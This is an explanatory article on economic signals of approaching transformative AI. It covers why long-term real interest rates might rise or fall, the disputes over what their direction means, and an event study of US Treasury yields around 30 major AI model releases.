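# Economic signals of approaching transformative AI whose expected direction is disputed

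## What it means for a signal to point in a known direction

Economic signals of transformative AI are measurements, such as interest rates, share prices, wages and electricity use, that forecasters watch for early evidence that AI is about to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters turn to the economy partly because their other methods are weak. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's record against, and they recommend watching many imperfect indicators at once. But for many economic indicators, credible models give conflicting predictions about whether they should rise or fall as transformative AI approaches.

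For example, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates when leading AI companies released major models, and stayed lower for weeks. (A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it pays out. It falls when investors bid up the bond's price.) In the textbook account, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher return, and good news about AI ought to push yields up. On that account, the fall means that the releases disappointed investors. Andrews and Farboodi's first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), leaned toward this view, suggesting that investors had lowered their growth expectations, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, or both. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also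 titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered the paper's question with one word, "No".

In an April 2026 post, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig interpret the same fall in yields as possible evidence of investors' faith in AI. Faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and government spending only a little, so investors who expect AI to speed up growth should regard government debt as safer and pay more for it. By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had added this and other interpretations to their paper, and they now say that what the fall implies about expected consumption is "model-dependent". Both camps accept the data but disagree about which way yields should have moved if investors had become more hopeful about AI.

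### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of its wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.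 Neither requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. A system that only generated hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. Open Philanthropy has since stressed that it means an extreme change, which may differ greatly from what others mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

Applying a definition like this takes judgement, and no published statistic measures it directly, so economists often use a growth rate instead. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, which now grows by about 3% a year. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%. By Davidson's account, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from there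 to 3%, so reaching 30% would be another tenfold increase. Growth that fast would also be unprecedented, which Davidson lists among the objections to expecting it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, adopt the 30% growth threshold as a rough approximation and distinguish two kinds of transformative AI. Aligned AI pursues human aims and raises world growth above 30% a year, while unaligned AI causes human extinction. This distinction matters for interpreting signals because investors might hope for the first outcome while fearing the second, and the two prospects need not move a given price in the same direction.

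Definitions of transformative AI also differ in whether they concern what AI can do or how the economy uses it. The expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to use the machines. Most economic signals respond to actual or expected use. Someone who doubts that adoption will be fast could therefore expect very capable machines soon but little movement in wages or output.

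### Forward-looking prices and recorded quantities

Some signals are prices that depend on what people expect. The price of a 30-year bond, for example, depends on what buyers expect over the next thirty years. If traders became convinced that ordinary investments would earn 10% a year from 2035 onwards, they would immediately sell long-term bonds yielding 2%. Bond prices would fall and yields would rise long before 2035, even if economic statistics had not yet changed.

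In a podcast interview, Benzell and Fradkin's *Basil Halperin*, one of the three economists who wrote the 30% paper argues for using such prices. Financial markets pool knowledge that many people hold separately, and traders who notice a mistaken price can make money by correcting it. Ideally, people would bet directly on the date of advanced AI, but Halperin complained that no market let them do so over a long horizon. Websites such as Metaculus collect forecasts but do not make forecasters stake money on them. Researchers therefore have to infer beliefs about AI from assets that people trade for other reasons.

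A price of this kind shows only what investors believe, not whether they are right. In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allowed for two explanations when long-term interest rates show no sign of advanced AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect the available information.) Either the technology is decades away, or the market is badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

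Other signals record what has already happened, such as output, wages, productivity, or the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. These figures depend less on anyone's opinion of the future, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose mostly recorded quantities for its Transformation Tracker, a set of twelve US indicators. The tracker's web page, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), describes a preference for direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators". But recorded figures arrive late, and the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warns against relying on "lagging indicators" in its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If growth reached 30% a year, a figure that arrived twelve months late would describe an economy nearly a quarter smaller than the current one.

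The two kinds overlap somewhat. Saving and business investment are recorded quantities, but a household that saves less because it expects to be rich is acting on a forecast, just as a bond trader is. To interpret such a figure, we need to know whether it responds to AI itself or to beliefs about AI.

### The sign of a signal and the likelihood ratio

The sign of a signal is the direction, up or down, in which it should move if transformative AI is coming closer. Before testing the indicators in its tracker, the Stanford team transforms each one so that an increase counts as evidence of transformation. This is possible only where the sign is known, and the team left out one candidate because of "ambiguity about the direction of the effect".

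A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that transformative AI is near, and then sees some economic measure rise. How far this should change the forecast depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of the rise if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule for updating is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

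and a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that the measure would rise 30% of the time in a world without transformative AI on the way. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Chance of a rise if transformative AI is near | Chance of a rise if it is not | Likelihood ratio | The forecaster's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
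| 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 11% |

The forecaster sees the same rise in every row. Whether it is evidence for or against approaching transformative AI depends on the theory of how the economy behaves beforehand. In the middle row, even a dramatic, widely reported rise is not evidence either way, because it was just as likely to happen anyway. A forecaster who gives the top and bottom rows equal weight would put the chance of a rise ahead of transformative AI at 37.5%, for a ratio of 1.25, which is very weak evidence.

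The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the top row is right and the measure fails to rise, the ratio is 40% divided by 70%, or about 0.57, and the forecast falls from 20% to 12.5%. A signal can also be weak even if everybody agrees on its direction. Share prices rise in ordinary booms and interest rates rise when governments borrow heavily, so a rise may also be likely without transformative AI, and the ratio then stays close to one.

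### The assumptions that fix the sign

Disagreements about sign mostly come down to a few properties of people and technologies.

The first group concerns saving and interest. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond that pays 5% when people expect prices to rise by 2% has a real rate of about 3%. Expected inflation is hard to observe, so where they can, Chow and colleagues prefer to use bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because the yields on these bonds are already real.

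Consumption smoothing is people's preference for spreading their spending evenly over time. Someone who earns $50,000 now and expects $200,000 in ten years would want to move some of that later spending forward, by saving less or borrowing, because an extra dollar does more good to a person who has few of them. Risk aversion, written γ, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the usual formula, doubling someone's spending cuts that value to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2, the figure Andrews and Farboodi assume in their main calculation. The name comes from gambling, where a person with a high γ refuses a fair coin toss for a large sum because the dollars won would be worth less to them than the dollars lost.

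The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) measures how readily people postpone spending when the return on saving rises. With an EIS of 0.5, a return one percentage point higher leads people to plan for their spending to grow half a percentage point faster each year. Over long periods, differences in the EIS have large effects. Under a standard formula in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the field, doubling the total return on savings between now and a future date multiplies spending at that date, relative to spending today, by 1.4 if the EIS is 0.5 and by four if it is 2.

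In the simplest models, the EIS is one divided by γ, because a single number governs both aversion to risk and aversion to consumption that varies over time. This is a modeling convenience, and some models separate the two. When returns rise, people typically save more of their wealth if the EIS is above one, to take advantage of the higher returns. If it is below one, they save less, because a smaller sum now will fund the same future consumption. Chow and colleagues also trace part of the uncertainty about share prices to the EIS.

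The price elasticity of demand (ε) is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a unit of computing halves. If ε is 0.5 throughout, buyers take about 1.4 times as much, and their total spending falls by almost 30%. If ε is 2, they take four times as much, and spending doubles. The same improvement in technology can therefore shrink the market if ε is below one or enlarge it if ε is above one.

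The last property is how easily machines substitute for workers. A digger that needs a driver is a complement to drivers, because a second digger is of little use until someone hires a second driver, while a digger that drives itself is a substitute for them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker when wages rise by one per cent relative to the cost of machines. Machines and workers are called gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

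Suppose machines and workers at first earn equal shares of income, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the standard formula gives slightly less than double the output, because the scarcity of workers limits production, and the workers' share of income rises to 99%. If the elasticity is 2, output grows about thirtyfold and the workers' share falls to 9%. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity today is no greater than one. They define transformative AI as AI that makes machines a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on their own. Their definition therefore includes an assumption about substitution that Karnofsky's leaves open.

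An analyst can assess a disputed signal by first identifying the assumption that determines its sign, then working through an example in which a different value of that assumption reverses the sign, and only then examining the data. Anyone who starts with the data can find an explanation for a movement in either direction, as the conflicting interpretations of bond yields show.

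## Real interest rates: why theory predicts a rise, and the models that predict a fall

Long-term real interest rates have the most developed theory of any disputed signal. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should push these rates up, whether people expect it to make them far richer or to kill everyone. They later turned the essay into an academic paper, which they were still revising in June 2026. People who expect to be far richer save less because they want to smooth their consumption over time, and people who expect everyone to die have little reason to save because nobody will be left to spend the savings. A forecaster can therefore look for a rise without first working out whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

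Firms' investment plans should also push real rates up. A company that expects AI to make its equipment more productive wants to buy more of it, and competes with other borrowers for the money. Andrews and Farboodi note, however, that good news about the future can lead firms to delay investments that are hard to undo and have uncertain payoffs, which temporarily reduces borrowing. Central bankers frame the question in terms of the natural rate, r*, the real short-term rate they expect once temporary shocks have passed. According to *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, a note from the bond-investment firm PIMCO, a growing share of central bankers think AI will raise r*.

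### The interest-rate formula

Someone who lends one more dollar for a year gives up the enjoyment it would buy today for the enjoyment that 1 + r dollars will buy next year, where r is the real interest rate. The lender discounts that future enjoyment for impatience and for the chance of dying before spending the money. Each dollar will also add less enjoyment if the lender is richer by then. People adjust their lending until the discounted future enjoyment equals the enjoyment they give up today.

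Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power −γ, and that the logarithm of spending growth follows a bell curve. The matching condition then simplifies to

r ≈ ρ + m + γμ − ½γ²σ²

- ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. A typical value is 1% a year.
- m is the yearly risk of extinction. A 1% chance each year adds about one percentage point to the rate.
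- μ is the mean growth of spending, measured in logarithms. It enters multiplied by γ, or risk aversion.
- σ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how uncertain people are about it. The term is negative because uncertainty leads to precautionary saving.

The minus sign is there because losses change the value of a dollar more than gains do. Suppose someone with γ = 2 has an even chance of doubling or halving their spending. An extra dollar will be worth a quarter as much to them if their spending doubles and four times as much if it halves, so on average it will be worth about twice as much as it is now. They therefore want to save more and will accept a lower return for doing so.

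Chow and colleagues write the same formula with one divided by the EIS in place of γ, and they count extinction risk as part of impatience. Their benchmark, which omits uncertainty, gives a real rate of 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1. In the historical data they collected, real rates never rose above 5%. Andrews and Farboodi add that m could equally stand for the chance of a world of unlimited abundance, since a bond payment is worth nothing to a person who already has everything they want, so bond prices alone cannot distinguish the two beliefs.

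### The evidence that growth raises rates

Chow and colleagues first tested the theory on inflation-linked bonds, using data for the United States from 1999, Britain from 1985, Canada from 1991 and Australia from 1995. For each country they plotted the real yield at the end of every year against average GDP growth over the following ten years, and for the United States and Britain over 15 and 20 years as well. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. However, the plots contain fewer independent observations than they appear to, because consecutive ten-year periods share nine years and the four economies tend to boom and slump together. The correlation also doesn't show that expected growth moved the rates. Chow and colleagues planned a causal test based on news of valuable patents, but it was still unfinished in their November 2023 draft.

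To widen the sample, they used ten-year forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries, produced by Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. They subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. Where they could, they also subtracted an estimate of default risk based on what investors pay for insurance against a government's default. Without that step, yields raised by fear of default would look like a sign of high expected growth.

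For each extra point of expected growth, real rates were about 0.6 points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds and about 0.2 points higher when measured with surveys. Chow and colleagues trust comparisons of changes over time more, since errors in measuring a country's default risk distort the level of its rate more than the change. The estimates based on changes were all positive and averaged 0.53 points of interest per point of growth. But expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in the changes, and only about 1% of the variation in the level of the survey-based rates. Chow and colleagues accept that many other things move real rates, but argue that the jump in growth from transformative AI should be large enough to outweigh them. That may well be right, but it extrapolates from growth differences of a few points to a change about ten times larger than any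 in the sample.

Andrews and Farboodi list several other studies in which growth and real rates had only a modest relationship, or even a negative one. Most of these used shorter-term rates or estimated expected inflation differently, and Chow and colleagues think both choices matter. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. The effect Chow and colleagues are looking for appears only once prices and wages have had time to adjust. Many older studies estimated expected inflation by projecting recent inflation forward. In September 2023 that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of a full percentage point is large compared with the movements these studies try to explain.

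The evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect, because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. They do not show how much an economy's interest rate would move if everyone faced the same risk at once. People who expect to die young may also still save for their children, who would not survive an extinction.

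### How uncertainty can reverse the sign

The formula itself allows the rate to fall when expected growth rises. The table assumes impatience of 1%, zero extinction risk and a γ of 2, and its growth figures are illustrative.

| Outlook | Mean growth μ | Uncertainty σ | Growth term γμ | Uncertainty term −½γ²σ² | Real rate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 2% | +4.0 | −0.1 | 4.9% |
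| Faster growth, equally certain | 5% | 2% | +10.0 | −0.1 | 10.9% |
| Faster growth, very uncertain | 5% | 20% | +10.0 | −8.0 | 3.0% |

Raising mean growth from 2% to 5% adds 6 points to the rate. Raising uncertainty from 2% to 20% subtracts about 7.9 points, leaving the rate nearly 2 points below where it began. An investor with the bottom row's outlook is more optimistic about AI than one with the top row's, but accepts a lower return on a safe bond.

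Whether the rate rises or falls here depends on γ. The growth term is proportional to γ and the uncertainty term to γ², so with these figures the rate falls only if γ is above about 1.5. If γ were 0.53, the average that Chow and colleagues estimated, the rate would rise by about one point. But that estimate comes from how rates respond to growth, and it measures risk aversion only if a single number governs both. Models that separate the two can have a weak response to growth and a strong response to risk. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses one such model, in which the EIS is 1, each point of growth adds one point to the rate, and ordinary uncertainty subtracts (γ − ½)σ². With γ at 3 in this model, the change from the top row to the bottom row would lower the rate by almost 7 points.

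An uncertainty of 20% looks extreme for ordinary years, because it means that spending falls by 14% or more in about one year out of six. Wachter and Wachter's model includes an economic disaster of that size, but they give it a yearly chance of 3.6%.

Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters more over long horizons, because an error in that rate repeats every year. Andrews and Farboodi derive a version of the formula in which the uncertainty term for such a permanent unknown grows with the number of years it applies. Over 20 years, with γ at 2, a standard deviation of just under 4 points is enough to cancel the 6 points that faster mean growth adds. Someone who expects growth to average about 5%, and would not be surprised by anything from 1% to 9%, has roughly this much uncertainty. That is fairly ordinary given how widely economists disagree about AI, and it makes a fall in rates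 much easier to believe for 20- or 30-year bonds than for short ones.

Uncertainty can lower the rate only if it includes a chance of losses. Chow and colleagues point out that if news raises people's future spending in some scenarios and lowers it in none, the rate must rise, however unsure people are about the size of the gain. Wachter and Wachter's model is an example. It treats AI progress as sudden booms in productivity, with a 4% chance of a boom each year in the long run, and leaves the chance of an economic disaster unchanged, so AI can disappoint people but not make them poorer. With risk aversion of 3, the safe rate rises from 3.63% to 4.16% in the limiting case where AI has taken over almost the whole economy. With risk aversion of 6, it still rises, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

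That chance can be quite small. Someone with γ = 2 who sees a five-in-six chance of being ten times richer in a decade, and a one-in-six chance of being half as rich as today, would accept almost the same interest rate as someone certain of 2% growth a year. Being ten times richer can at most make an extra dollar nearly worthless, while being half as rich makes it four times as valuable. Because the bond pays out in both cases, it insures against the bad outcome, and people will accept a low return for that insurance.

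By the same reasoning, investors who worry that AI will cause wars or economic collapse push interest rates down, while those who worry that it will kill everyone push them up. In the formula, a 1% yearly chance of human extinction raises the rate by about one percentage point. With γ at 2, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's spending lowers it by about three. Savings would be very valuable to survivors of such a disaster but useless after extinction. Government bonds insure against a disaster only if the government that issued them can still pay afterwards.

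### When the gains go to shareholders

The formula so far assumes a single person whose spending grows as fast as the economy. In practice, people's spending grows at different rates, and the interest rate depends on the spending of those who trade safe bonds. Caleb Maresca of New York University builds on this point in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his model, AI can automate most human labour, and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when he assumes that firms adopt AI very quickly.

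The result comes from workers who live on their wages and have no access to risky investments. They expect AI to take their income and can protect themselves only with safe assets, so they compete to hold those assets and push the return down. Maresca writes that they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", in a passage that appears in Blockworks' newsletter on his work, *AI could send interest rates higher*.

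The rate the formula predicts depends heavily on whose expectations set it. If impatience stays at 1%, γ stays at 2 and uncertainty is ignored, shareholders who expect their spending to grow by 11% a year would lend only at 23% or more. Workers in the same economy who expect their spending to shrink by 1% a year would lend at −1%. If shareholders can borrow freely from workers, they will, and the rate will settle somewhere between the two. If they do not borrow, the workers' expectations alone set the rate, at around −1%.

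Chow and colleagues answered this objection in the original essay, before Maresca published his model. They argue that an asset price is roughly an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, so if a small elite gets most of the gains, its wish to spend early will largely determine the interest rate. This reply is strong if the elite is willing to borrow against its shares, but weaker if the shares are so risky that borrowing against them could ruin their owners. The equity premium of over 20% in Maresca's model suggests that shares there are that risky.

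They also argue that growth above 30% a year could not happen without benefits across the economy. The previous section's example of machines that substitute for workers gives this some support, because workers' pay rises more than fivefold even as their share of income shrinks. But growth in Maresca's case is 11%, and the bond price depends on whether workers fear a loss. They may fear one, and save against it, even if they would gain on average.

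In the November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues treat inequality more formally, using a standard model in which households face private risks to their income. The model's interest-rate formula has an additional negative term, which reflects the precautionary motive of the household that most wants to save. If that term stays the same size, faster growth raises the rate by as much as it would without the term. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI not making private risks worse, while Maresca's depends on AI making them much worse.

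PIMCO's note presents a version of Maresca's view from an investor's perspective. PIMCO argues that new technology in the late 1990s made workers more productive and raised incomes widely, but it reads current share prices as a sign that a narrow group will capture the gains from AI. Households that fear displacement would then save more and buy safe assets, so AI would affect interest rates as an increase in risk does, even if it raises growth in the long run. This explanation is easier to check than a claim about what bondholders are thinking, because researchers can compare it with surveys of household worries and data on saving by income group.

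Maresca does not think the rate must fall. In his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to own capital before AI arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. He regards the two papers as showing the range of theoretical possibilities. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a model by Ricardo Caballero in which AI enriches households that save a large part of any gain, and their extra saving holds rates down.

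### When government debt becomes safer

The formula describes a loan that the borrower is certain to repay. A US government bond carries some risk that the government will fail to repay it or will let inflation erode its value, and the yield includes compensation for that risk. If AI makes the government's finances sounder, this compensation can shrink while the rate on a perfectly safe loan rises.

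Kung, Paron and Lustig base their argument on this. They start from estimates by the US Congress's budget forecaster, the Congressional Budget Office, which show what happens to the budget if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years. The government loses $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Revenue is sensitive to growth because people move into higher tax brackets as their incomes rise. Most spending is not sensitive to growth; for example, Medicare spending depends on how many people reach 65, and Social Security pensions rise only with inflation once a person starts to draw them.

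Applying these sensitivities to 30 years of budget projections, they find that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. An extra half point would raise it by $6.5 trillion and leave debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. They estimate that if markets fully priced in the smaller gain, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although a technical note under the same post gives 101. They let real interest rates rise with growth, so their calculation already includes the effect that Chow and colleagues describe. When they hold rates fixed, the gain from the extra 0.1 points roughly doubles, to $2.5 trillion.

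Uncertainty lowers yields through this channel as well. Because revenue grows faster than the economy, the debt gains more from good growth surprises than it loses from equally large bad ones. Kung and his co-authors estimate that half a point of growth uncertainty in either direction is worth $0.7 trillion. An investor who has no idea whether AI will help or hurt growth might therefore still pay a little more for Treasury bonds.

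The main condition is that Congress not use up the windfall through tax cuts or new spending. Kung and his co-authors acknowledge that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. PIMCO points out that their framework also leaves out any increase in transfers, and demand for transfers would grow if AI displaced many workers. If AI also shifted income from wages to profits, revenue might rise by less than past experience suggests, because the government taxes the two differently.

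Economists who accept the mechanism disagree greatly about its size. Wachter and Wachter consider a boost of two percentage points of growth a year for 30 years, which would cut US debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65%. They estimate that the drop in default risk could offset 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in the safe rate, or possibly more. That is about half the effect on yields in Kung, Paron and Lustig's smaller case, which assumes one-twentieth as much extra growth. One reason is that Wachter and Wachter count only default risk, which is small for the United States, while Kung, Paron and Lustig also include lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds.

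The direct evidence so far favours the smaller figure. If good news about AI had led investors to see US debt as much safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen when that news arrived. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price around model releases, though this counts only against the part of the argument that concerns default. Wachter and Wachter note that the channel works mainly for governments with heavy debts. Good AI news should therefore lower yields more in those countries than in countries with little debt, a difference forecasters could look for.

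### When new goods keep money valuable

Nicholas Decker disputes the claim that expecting growth makes people save less. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, he argues that growth lets people buy new things as well as more of what they already buy. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mostly improves goods and invents new ones, a dollar might do more for a person in the future than it does now, and people who foresaw this would save more. On this view, high saving and falling interest rates could be signs that advanced AI is coming.

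The television example is weaker than it looks. Suppose everything a person buys becomes twice as good at the same price. Each dollar now buys twice as much enjoyment, but the person is also, in effect, twice as rich and so values additional enjoyment less. If γ is 2, an extra unit of enjoyment is worth a quarter as much as before, so a dollar is worth half as much, and people save less, as in the standard account. A general improvement in quality makes a dollar more valuable only if γ is below 1. The argument is stronger for new kinds of products that satisfy wants no existing product could, because they would give people who want nothing more of what is now on sale a new reason to want money.

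Chow and colleagues accept this point. They discuss a result by the economist Philip Trammell in which a steady supply of new goods keeps the value of an extra dollar high even though spending grows without limit. In that case, the prospect of aligned AI would not change the real rate, and only the fear of extinction would raise it. The same holds if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, since growth that lifts all households equally gives nobody a reason to save less. The rate depends on the expected change in the value of an extra dollar, and growth matters only because it usually makes that value fall.

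New goods would lower the rate only if they more than offset this fall. In the earlier example, faster growth added 6 points to the rate. Just to bring the rate back to where it started, new goods would have to raise the value of a dollar, at any given level of spending, by 6% a year more than they do today.

History gives little reason to expect this. Commenting on Decker's *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who had raised the same point earlier judged that new goods have historically softened the fall in the value of an extra dollar without reversing it. The commenter expects the same of growth driven by AI and thinks most investors would too. On this reading, Decker has shown that interest rates don't directly reveal investors' beliefs about AI, but low rates remain some evidence that most investors do not expect transformative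 AI soon. Chow and colleagues' positive estimates also support this view, since they come from decades in which mobile phones and the internet spread around the world.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that AI might break the historical pattern by lengthening human life, since very rich people would value few purchases more than extra decades to enjoy their money. The commenter agreed that this could make a dollar more valuable in the future, depending on what the extra years cost, how much more a second added century costs than a first, and how heavily people discount distant years. People could buy long life without having saved for it if it were cheap, but if each added decade cost more than the one before, even people who expected to become very rich would have a reason to save now.

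## How bond markets moved when new AI models were released

If the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates, long-term yields should rise when a company releases a model that is better than investors expected. Economists test predictions like this with event studies, which measure how prices move around the dates of a certain kind of news. Andrews and Farboodi ran one on AI model releases and found that yields fell. How much a forecaster can learn from this depends on how reliable the finding is and whether bond traders think about transformative AI at all.

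### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models. They chose these four companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare the answers of rival models. They prefer release dates to dates such as earnings announcements because a release mainly brings news about what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

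For each date they followed the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US Treasury bonds from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after. At some maturities yields fell by more than ten basis points on average, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond that pays out in 20 years by about 2%. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because information leaked. METR, which evaluates AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

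The windows around model releases overlap. In 2025 there were 16 release dates, each with a window of 61 trading days, so a typical trading day fell inside roughly four windows. To account for this, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all the releases whose windows include that day. They concede that this fully corrects for the overlap only if every release has the same effect.

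Bond yields also move for many reasons unrelated to AI. To see how often chance would produce such a fall in yields, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random "placebo" dates, with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. If few of the random sets give a result as extreme as the real one, the p-value is low and chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the researchers examined twelve bond series, and any one of them could look striking by luck, the corrected p-value compares the most extreme result among the twelve with the most extreme result in each random set.

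This test assumes that companies time their releases at random within a year, but one company's release can hurry another's. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran another test, keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the corrected p-values from both tests. Its last two rows split the releases by whether forecasters took them as a sign of faster or slower progress.

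| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For all 30 releases together, only the random-date test with the 15-day window meets this threshold. Testing two windows also gives two chances to find a low p-value, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller one, which gives 0.078. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is therefore suggestive but not strong.

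### Releases that brought forecasts forward

Andrews and Farboodi grouped the releases by how a Metaculus forecast changed over the 15 trading days on either side of each one. The forecast is for when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including a conversation with judges who try to identify it as an AI. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which they label "faster", and later around 13, which they label "slower". Yields fell by a large amount around the faster releases, while the falls around the slower ones were small enough to be chance.

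In the 15-day window, the ten-year inflation-linked yield also tended to fall more when a release brought the forecast forward by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the 30-day window the correlation was 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

The results for faster releases also held up fairly well when Andrews and Farboodi varied the method. GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank unsettled bond markets, which could have distorted the results. Dropping that date, or any other single date, changes little. Dropping certain combinations of two or three dates makes the results statistically insignificant but doesn't change their direction. At longer maturities, the fall remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

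This split makes it hard to explain the fall in yields as disappointment with AI. If new models had disappointed investors, yields should have fallen most around the releases that made forecasters push their dates back. Investors may instead have expected faster AI to leave them with less to spend, which would also lower yields.

Yields did not rise around the slower releases, which is odd if faster progress lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases were not really bad news about AI progress. Another Metaculus question asks whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, and the forecast probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the average faster release and by 0.5 points around the average slower one. On that measure, the slower releases were also good news, but less so than the faster ones. However, nearly all of this difference comes from releases in 2022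 and 2023, because by late 2023 forecasters already put the probability above 95%.

### Extreme outcomes or ordinary growth

A fall in yields could mean that investors expected less growth than before, or that they thought human extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi compare the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that pays out on the same date, to separate beliefs about extreme outcomes from other beliefs. Suppose the ordinary bond costs $60 and the inflation-linked one $80, and investors lower their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome before that date from 10% to 5%. Both prices rise by 5.6%, to about $63 and $84, and the ratio between them stays at 0.75. If only beliefs about extreme outcomes had changed around releases, the ratio would not have moved.

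In fact the ratio rose for maturities of nine years or more, most clearly for the longest. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that beliefs about extreme outcomes cannot explain everything. But the two bonds differ mainly in their protection against inflation, so lower expected inflation alone would raise the ratio, and they suggest that this is what happened. The fall in real yields could therefore still have come from a lower perceived chance of extinction or abundance. The check shows that investors changed their minds about something besides extreme outcomes, but not necessarily about growth.

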